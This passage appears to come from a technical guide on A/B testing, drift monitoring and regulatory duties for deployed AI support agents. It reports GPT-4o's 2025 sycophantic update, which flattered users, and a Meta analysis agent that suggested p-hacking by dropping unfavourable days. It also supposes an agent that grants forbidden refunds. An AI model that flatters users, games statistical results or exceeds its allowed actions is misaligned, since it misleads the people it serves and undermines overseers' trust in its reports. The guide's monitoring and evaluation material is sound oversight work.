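√[(0.792 × 0.208 + 0.816 × 0.184) / 2,750] ≈ 1.07 points

The 95% interval is therefore 0.3 to 4.5 points. With 20,000 tasks a week, the new strategy would prevent between 60 and 900 failures.

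If the new strategy costs $0.05 more per task, that adds $1,000 a week. If each failure costs the company $4 in staff time, the new strategy has to prevent 250 failures a week to pay for itself, which is a gain of 1.25 points. The measured gain is statistically significant, but the interval includes gains too small to cover the cost.

Safety limits should be checked against a confidence interval too. Suppose the company will accept a rise of at most 2 points in the share of tasks in which the agent misstates company policy. The share rises from 10% to 10.5%, with a confidence interval for the change of −1.1 to 2.1 points. The rise isn't statistically significant, but the company can't rule out a rise above the limit because the interval extends past 2 points.

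*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's fixed rule for combining the results of different metrics. At least one success metric must improve significantly, and every guardrail metric must stay within its limit. No metric may get significantly worse, and the test must pass quality checks such as the one for sample ratio mismatch.

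### Testing many metrics

If the new strategy changes none of 20 independent metrics, testing each at the 5% level still gives a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false finding. A Bonferroni correction brings that chance below 5%, but the test then needs about 90% more tasks to keep the same power. With only two success metrics, it would need about 21% more.

Schultzberg (2026) points out in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* that only success metrics need the Bonferroni correction. Any one of them can trigger a release, so each adds a chance of a false success. But a strategy has to pass every guardrail. If it breaks one limit, it can get through only if the test of that limit is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other guardrails there are. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, the threshold for each success metric is therefore 5% divided by 2, or 2.5%,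 rather than 5% divided by 12, or about 0.4%.

Using many guardrails can block good strategies. If a harmless strategy has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Each test would need a power of about 98% to raise that chance to 80%.

Even with a single metric, many significant results will be false if most of the changes tested do nothing. Schultzberg cites Berman and Van den Bulte, who analyzed nearly 5,000 effects and estimated that about 70% of the changes had no real effect and that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false.

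### The winner's curse

A significant result also tends to exaggerate the gain. Suppose the new strategy's true gain is 1 point and the standard error is 1.07. An estimated gain is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 1.07, or about 2.1 points, so every significant estimate is at least double the true gain. About 15% of such tests would produce a significant gain, and those estimates would average about 2.7 points. The 2.4-point gain in the example could easily come from a strategy whose true gain is 1 point, which would be too small to cover the strategy's cost.

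A published A/B test with 919 visits found that rounding the corners of buttons raised the click-through rate by 55% (p = 0.037). Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the test on three websites with 1.9 to 2.8 million users each and measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant (*Power Analysis is Essential*, 2025).

*Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to eight large tests of four popular design changes. All eight effects were substantially smaller than previously claimed. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. Even with a median of 2.4 million users, the tests were too small to measure effects on purchases or revenue, so the researchers had to use measures such as clicks. The same arithmetic applies to tests of agent strategies, but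 those strategies can differ from one another much more than website buttons do, so these results may be a poor guide to them.

One remedy is to shrink the estimate towards zero, based on how much earlier strategies really differed. If σ is the standard error and τ is the variance of true effects in past tests, the adjusted estimate is

estimate × τ / (τ + σ²)

If past effects varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 2.4-point gain shrinks to 2.4 × 1 / (1 + 1.07²), or about 1.1 points. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that shrinks large estimates less and would give about 1.4 points here. The researchers tried both on 167 experiments that Meta had later repeated on new samples. On average, the simple formula brought the first estimates 12% closer to the repeated results, and the new version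 brought them 21% closer. A company that has run only a few tests can't estimate the standard deviation of past effects well, so it may learn more from repeating the test.

Kohavi (2022) recommends repeating experiments that give surprising results and combining the runs to get a lower p-value. The second run alone gives a fairer estimate of the size of the gain, because the company selected the first run for its large gain.

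An exaggerated lead matters most when the new strategy costs more. If both strategies cost the same and switching is easy, it is sensible to choose the one with the better result even if its lead is exaggerated. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overestimating the chosen strategy from losing value by failing to choose the best one.

### When one segment gets worse

An overall gain can hide a loss on one type of request. Suppose the 2.4 points consist of gains of 5 points on simple requests and 3 on medium ones, and a loss of 5 on hard ones:

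0.50 × 5 + 0.30 × 3 − 0.20 × 5 = 2.4

Each arm includes only about 550 hard requests, so the standard error of their difference is about 3 points and the interval runs from −11 to 1. Even if the new strategy were 2.4 points better on every type, a test of this size would show a loss on hard requests about one time in five. The company should therefore treat the reversal as a reason to test further. A test with about 1,560 hard requests per arm would have 80% power to detect a 5-point loss. Until then, the company could use the new strategy only for simple and medium requests, provided it can distinguish them from hard ones before the agent starts.

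### Novelty and delayed outcomes

Users may react strongly to a change at first and then get used to it. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) gives the example of notifications, which people may answer eagerly before learning to ignore them. The method it describes looks for a steady trend in the daily difference between the arms.

Each day's results mix new and returning users, so a trend in the measured gain doesn't isolate the novelty effect. Suppose the new support strategy adds 5 points in a customer's first conversation with it and 1 point in later ones. If first conversations make up 80% of the traffic in week one and 20% in week four, the measured gain falls from 4.2 points to 1.8. Both figures overstate the long-term gain of 1 point. Other changes over time can produce the same trend, so it is better to compare the gain in first conversations with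 the gain in later ones. That comparison can also mislead if one strategy drives certain customers away.

Some outcomes also reverse after the test appears to be over. Suppose the old strategy succeeds in 79.2% of cases, and 3% of those successes lead to a renewed complaint within 30 days. Its lasting success rate is then 76.8%. If the new strategy succeeds in 81.6% of cases but closes them too hastily, and 7% of its successes lead to renewed complaints, its lasting rate is 75.9%. A company that counted successes on the day of the conversation would wrongly choose the new strategy.

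### A shift during the test

A shift cancels out of the difference if it affects both arms equally, but not if one strategy handles the new tasks better.

Suppose a two-week test starts with the old strategy at 80% and the new one at 81%. In the second week the company launches a product, and 10% of requests now concern it. The old strategy succeeds on 40% of these and the new one on 69%, while nothing changes for the other requests. The gaps are

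week 1: 81% − 80% = 1 point

week 2: (0.9 × 81% + 0.1 × 69%) − (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%) = 3.8 points

The average gain of 2.4 points is a correct estimate for those two weeks but a poor forecast. The gain will be 3.8 points if the new requests stay at 10% of traffic and 1 point if they disappear after the launch. Random assignment shows how the strategies compared during the test, as *A/B Testing and Best-arm Identification for Linear Bandits with Robustness to Non-stationarity* (2023) explains, but it can't predict how they will compare afterwards. Li (2025), in *Learning Across Experiments and Time*, warns against pooling early and late results when the effect is changing. A weekly breakdown would show the change here.

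### When a result expires

An A/B test compares two agent strategies using particular models, prompts and tools, on the customers the company has at the time. When any of these changes, the company has to decide whether the result still holds.

A change in the mix of requests is the easiest to handle. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *TEA-Time*, note that reweighting can correct for a different mix of users but not for a change in how the same users respond. In the segment example, if the share of simple requests falls to 40% and that of hard ones rises to 30%, the expected gain drops from 2.4 points to

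0.40 × 5 + 0.30 × 3 − 0.30 × 5 = 1.4 points

For other changes over time, Parikh and colleagues use a different pair of treatments as an anchor. If that pair differed by 4 points in March and by 2 in June, they would halve the effect measured in any other March test to estimate its effect in June. This works only if all the effects change by the same factor over time. That is plausible for seasonal demand but much less so after a model upgrade, which may make one prompt unnecessary and another more useful.

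The result of an A/B test can become outdated even when customers seem the same. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares two experiments that included the same subscription offer. The subscribers had similar recorded features, but the offer's effect over time looked different, so the researchers used only the newer experiment to plan for future subscribers.

The support company should therefore rerun the test after any change to the model, and after changes to the prompt or tools that could affect the two strategies differently. It can also keep a random 5% of customers on the old strategy after the release to see whether the gain lasts as conditions change.

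### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company's checks had found:

- The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour. None of the evaluations for deployment specifically tracked sycophancy.
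- In the A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. These tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

OpenAI released the model because users had responded well to it, despite a vague unease about it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

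The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also admits to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

The training reward also made the A/B test a weaker check, because OpenAI had used the same kind of rating to train the model and to judge it. A model trained to earn approval is likely to do well on a test that measures approval.

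OpenAI has since promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.

OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how much approval rose or whether a longer test would have given a different result. The case shows that users' approval can rise while the quality the developer intended falls, but not that this is common or that a tester's unease should always outweigh the data. The support company faces the same risk, since a customer who receives a refund that policy forbids will probably rate the agent highly. The main outcome in its A/B tests should therefore be whether the agent solved the problem within company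 policy, with ratings as a secondary measure.

### Agents that help diagnose experiments

Companies now use agents to investigate A/B tests as well as to take part in them. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent at Meta. A language model chooses which checks to run and in what order, but ordinary code calculates every number the agent reports. People use it mostly for routine work. About 45% of requests are for results, and another 20% for diagnosis and health checks.

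In one case, the agent investigated a metric that was behaving oddly and found in ten minutes that the software had been counting it twice on days when the versions of an experiment rotated. Daley and colleagues estimate that the investigation would have stayed open for a day without the agent, but they don't report how often its diagnoses are right.

They report that an LLM judge found the system's answers noticeably less accurate on an internal forum, where it didn't use the fixed report format it uses elsewhere. The system can also fail to load the instructions it needs for a task, and this triggers no error.

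The most serious problem was p-hacking, which means searching through analyses until one gives a significant result. In several sessions, the agent suggested techniques such as removing days with unfavourable results. Some users requested p-hacking directly, for example by asking whether any seven-day period was significant. In a four-week test of two identical strategies, checking just the four separate weeks gives a 19% chance of at least one significant result, and checking the other overlapping seven-day periods raises that chance further.

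Removing a single day of data can make an A/B test result significant. In a 14-day test, dropping the worst day typically raises the estimated gain by about half a standard error. With a standard error of 1.07, that could turn a non-significant gain of 1.7 points into a significant one of 2.2. Analysts could always do this by hand, but with an agent each attempt takes almost no effort. Meta now audits finished sessions for requests or suggestions to drop data in this way. Daley and colleagues allow any analysis for debugging, but want launch decisions to use the metrics, success criteria and duration that the team fixed before the test.

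### Choosing what to do next

The company can work down this table and take the first decision that applies. The examples use the support agent's break-even gain of 1.25 points and its 2-point limit on extra policy errors.

| Decision | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The arms aren't comparable, or the model, harness or users have changed in a way that reweighting can't correct | 500 tasks are missing from one arm and nobody knows what happened to them |
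| Reject | The whole interval lies below the smallest worthwhile gain, or the strategy clearly breaks a safety limit | The gain is between −0.5 and 1.0 points, or policy errors rise by 3 to 5 points |
| Extend | The interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable results, and the plan allowed for more data with a test that permits repeated looks; otherwise, start a new test on new customers | The gain is between 0.3 and 4.5 points, and the change in policy errors is between −1.1 and 2.1 points |
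| Release | The whole interval lies above the smallest worthwhile gain, every safety limit holds, delayed outcomes have arrived, and people who read a sample of conversations found no serious new problem | The gain is between 1.6 and 3.2 points, and policy errors rise by at most 1 point |

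## Responding to an alarm and testing the monitor

After an alarm, the support company should first limit the harm, often before it has a full diagnosis, and then make a repair that fits the cause. If the agent is telling 1,800 customers a week the wrong return period, the company can send those questions to staff while it looks for the cause.

### Matching the response to the cause

| Cause | Response | What to check |
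|---|---|---|
| A faulty release | Roll back to the previous version | The old version still works with today's tools and rented model |
| A broken data feed | Repair the pipeline | Records saved during the fault may still be wrong |
| An attack, or an agent that exceeds its task | Restrict the agent's permissions | The restriction covers every route to the same action |
| Unclear, or a new kind of request | Have people label more cases | The sample is random within each type of request |
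| A lasting shift that lowers performance | Retrain the model, or correct the prompt or documents | The new data and labels are sound |
| A harmless shift | Accept it and give the drift test a new reference | Success on each type of request still matches the original baseline |

A rollback can make sense even when the release probably isn't to blame. Suppose success falls by 3 points just after a release that the company expected to bring a gain of 1 point. At $4 per failure, the fall costs $2,400 a week and the expected gain is worth $800. Rolling back saves $2,400 a week if the release caused the fall and loses $800 if it didn't, so it pays whenever the chance that the release is to blame exceeds

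800 / (2,400 + 800) = 25%

If the fault is mild, the company can roll back the release for a random half of its customers and compare the two halves to test whether the release caused the fault.

Restricting an agent's permissions is the safest first step when it can do irreversible damage. If the agent starts granting forbidden refunds, the company can require a person to approve each refund. With 1,000 refunds a week and two minutes per approval, that takes about 33 hours of staff time a week, which is expensive but manageable for a week or two.

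### Why automatic retraining can make matters worse

Some companies retrain a model automatically whenever a drift test raises an alarm. This works if the world has changed and the new data describe it correctly, but an alarm doesn't establish either. Retraining can also overwrite the model that engineers need for their investigation.

Corrupted data are the simplest hazard of retraining. In the earlier example, the music service's software recorded zeros when it failed to match users to their listening. A model retrained on those records learns that zero listening is only a weak sign that a subscriber will leave. Once engineers repair the software, zeros again come mostly from people who have stopped listening, and the retrained model underestimates their risk of leaving.

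Late labels cause a different error. Suppose 10% of refund claims are fraudulent, but the support company discovers only 60% of the frauds within a month. If it retrains on last month's claims and treats every claim without a confirmed fraud as honest, only 6% of the training claims will be labeled as fraud. The frauds it misses are also likely to be the subtle ones. The company can avoid this by training only on claims old enough to have reliable labels, but the model will always lag behind new kinds of fraud.

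The hardest case is a system whose own actions change the outcomes it learns from. For example, a hypothetical hospital model warns doctors when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have a certain warning sign, and 40% of them would deteriorate without extra treatment, compared with 2% of the other 9,000. The model flags everyone with the sign, doctors treat them, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations among them.

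| | Without warnings | With warnings and treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 180 of 9,000 (2%) | 180 of 9,000 (2%) |
| Share of all deteriorations that the model flagged | 69% | 53% |

The model seems to have become much worse, although it identifies the same patients as before and has helped prevent 200 deteriorations. If the hospital retrains it on the new records, it assigns a 20% risk to patients with the sign. That is below the 30% warning threshold, so the model stops flagging these patients, doctors stop giving the extra treatment, and 400 patients deteriorate again. The next retraining then restores the warnings, and the cycle can repeat.

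Vaid, Sawant and colleagues measured this effect by simulation in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023). They used records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions from two American health systems and varied how often doctors followed a model's advice and how well the treatment worked. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. Specificity also fell by 8% to 15% when a new model for predicting deaths was trained after a kidney injury model was already in use. Because the treatment effects were simulated, the loss could be quite different in a working hospital.

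The hospital should at least record every warning and every treatment that followed. Those records aren't enough to estimate untreated risk, because doctors tend to treat the patients who look sickest. Randomly withholding warnings would give a much better estimate, but it is hard to justify when the treatment is known to help. The hospital can instead introduce the warnings ward by ward in random order, or compare patients just above the warning threshold with those just below it. The support company can experiment more freely. If its fraud classifier blocks claims, the company never learns which of them were honest, but it can approve a random 1% of the small claims it would otherwise block and record what happens.

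The company should put a retrained model through the same replay and canary stages as any other new release, and keep the old model ready.

### An alarm budget

A company can investigate only so many alarms. Suppose the support company runs 200 automatic checks a day, each with a 1% false alarm rate. On a typical day one check has a real fault behind it, and the power to detect it is 80%. The expected numbers of alarms are

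false alarms: 199 × 1% ≈ 2.0 a day

real alarms: 1 × 80% = 0.8 a day

share of alarms that are real: 0.8 / 2.8 ≈ 29%

Seven out of ten investigations will therefore find nothing, and engineers who learn this may start to ignore the alarms. Two changes to the rule would help:

| Rule | False alarms per day | Power on the day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% threshold | 2.0 | 80% | 29% |
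| 0.1% threshold | 0.2 | 53% | 73% |
| 1% threshold, then a second test at 1% on fresh data | 0.02 | 64% | 97% |

The second test does better than the stricter threshold on both counts, and the company runs it only about three times a day. Each run needs a fresh sample of the same size, and the test can't remove false alarms whose cause persists, such as a changed log format. The figures for the stricter threshold assume a normally distributed test statistic.

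The company could also start from the number of false alarms that staff can handle and work back to the thresholds. If the limit is two a week, it could give 20 critical checks, such as those on refund amounts, a daily false alarm rate of 1% each. Together, these would average 1.4 false alarms a week, so the other 180 checks would need a daily rate of about 0.05% each.

Checks that use the same data tend to go off together. One public holiday might trigger 30 of them, so the company should group alarms that share a time and source into one incident. It should also record how many alarms turn out to be real. If it expected 14 or 15 of the first 50 to be real and only 5 are, then real faults are rarer than it assumed or the checks are worse than designed.

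### Inserting known faults

The calculated power of a monitor holds only if the logs, judge and alarm software all work. The company can test this by putting known faults into a copy of the system that uses stored requests and test versions of the tools, so that nobody receives a real refund. Someone who doesn't run the monitor should choose the fault and its starting time at random.

| Fault | How to insert it | What should respond |
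|---|---|---|
| 3-point decline | Replace 3.75% of successful replies with known wrong ones, which lowers success from 80% to 77% | CUSUM, after about 1,500 checked tasks |
| Changed request mix | Resample stored requests so that the mix moves from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 | The drift test within a day, and CUSUM later |
| Broken tool | Make the order database omit fields for 10% of orders but still return a success code | The count of incomplete tool results, within hours |
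| Swapped model | Send requests to a different model under the old name | The check on the rented model, at its next run |

Replacing replies with wrong ones is a better test than changing scores from "pass" to "fail", because the judge or the human checkers must then detect the errors. Some tests should include a change that one part of the monitor should ignore. A shift to an 80/10/10 mix should trigger the drift test but not the quality alarm, since success rises. If the company changes the refund policy but not the agent's help pages, the drift tests should not trigger, and the human checks should find the fault in about a day.

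The company should record the detection rate and the delay for each kind of fault. If the monitor catches 18 of 20 inserted faults, the detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 97%. An average delay of three days over the 18 detected faults leaves out the two it missed, so the share of all inserted faults detected within a fixed time, such as a week, is a more honest measure.

Measuring the false alarm rate takes much more data. CUSUM with h = 5 should raise a false alarm about every 54,000 checks, so a month without one is no evidence that the threshold is right. The company can build a stream of 540,000 checks by resampling whole ordinary days, which keeps clusters of related failures intact. This stream should produce about ten false alarms. If it produces 25, either the tasks are less independent than the formula assumes or the success rate varies from day to day. In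 both cases, the company should raise the threshold.

Inserted faults are usually ones somebody thought of, so the company should add a fault to the collection for every real incident the monitor missed. It should also mark all inserted records, or they may end up in a training set or a baseline.

### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. High-risk systems are those for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and those in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The support company's agent would probably not count as high-risk.

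The current text of Article 72 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Providers must base this work on a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The article leaves the choice of metrics, sample sizes and alarm thresholds to them.

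*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules. Their start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The earlier dates are from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

It is less clear when Article 72 takes effect. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX, which has the general starting date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a legislation tracker page, lists the duty as already in force for products in Section A of Annex I. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and the requirements it must keep meeting, are in the postponed sections, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of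 the EU AI Act* gives 2027 and 2028 for high-risk systems. The later dates seem more likely to be correct, but a provider of an Annex I product would be wise to ask its national authority.

These rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date, so replacing its model in response to an alarm could bring it under them. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

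Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider must also inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. It should therefore save the faulty version before rolling back or retraining. A drop in accuracy that causes no such harm isn't a serious incident.

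The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, including a template that is voluntary according to the regulation's recitals. The final guidance on incident reports was originally due in August 2025 but had not appeared as of summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers of medical devices, with or without AI, to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, usually within 30 days. US law also lets the FDA authorise a plan for future changes in advance, so a manufacturer can retrain a model within agreed limits without a new application each time. No general FDA rule requires manufacturers to test for drift, though the conditions for a particular device may.

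On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. It was interested in ways of "identifying and managing performance drift", including changes in inputs and outputs, as quoted in Newberger's *Request for Comments* (2025). It also asked what should trigger a reassessment, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is not draft or final guidance and proposes no policy change, so it creates no duty. No FDA guidance based on the responses is easy to find.

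### Evidence for an outsider

Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a guide to monitoring plans under the AI Act. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* lists its main elements, which include performance indicators, automatic alerts, regular accuracy tests, training for supervisors and a contingency plan. A company could have all of these and still miss most faults, so an outsider should ask for results as well:

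1. The monitoring plan, with proof that the company set the baseline, the smallest decline that matters and the alarm rules before it saw the data.
2. Recent performance estimates with their margins of error, based on random samples that people have checked, and access to enough records to score a fresh sample independently.
3. The results of fault insertion, including the misses.
4. A list of every alarm, its cause and the time until someone acted, along with every decline that customers reported before the monitor did.
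5. A timed rehearsal of a rollback and of the steps for restricting the system's permissions.

The fourth item can show that a monitor no longer works. The support company's CUSUM monitor should raise about three false alarms a year, so even if the agent never gets worse, the chance of a year without alarms is only about 6%. Such a year would be a good reason to check whether the monitor is still receiving data.
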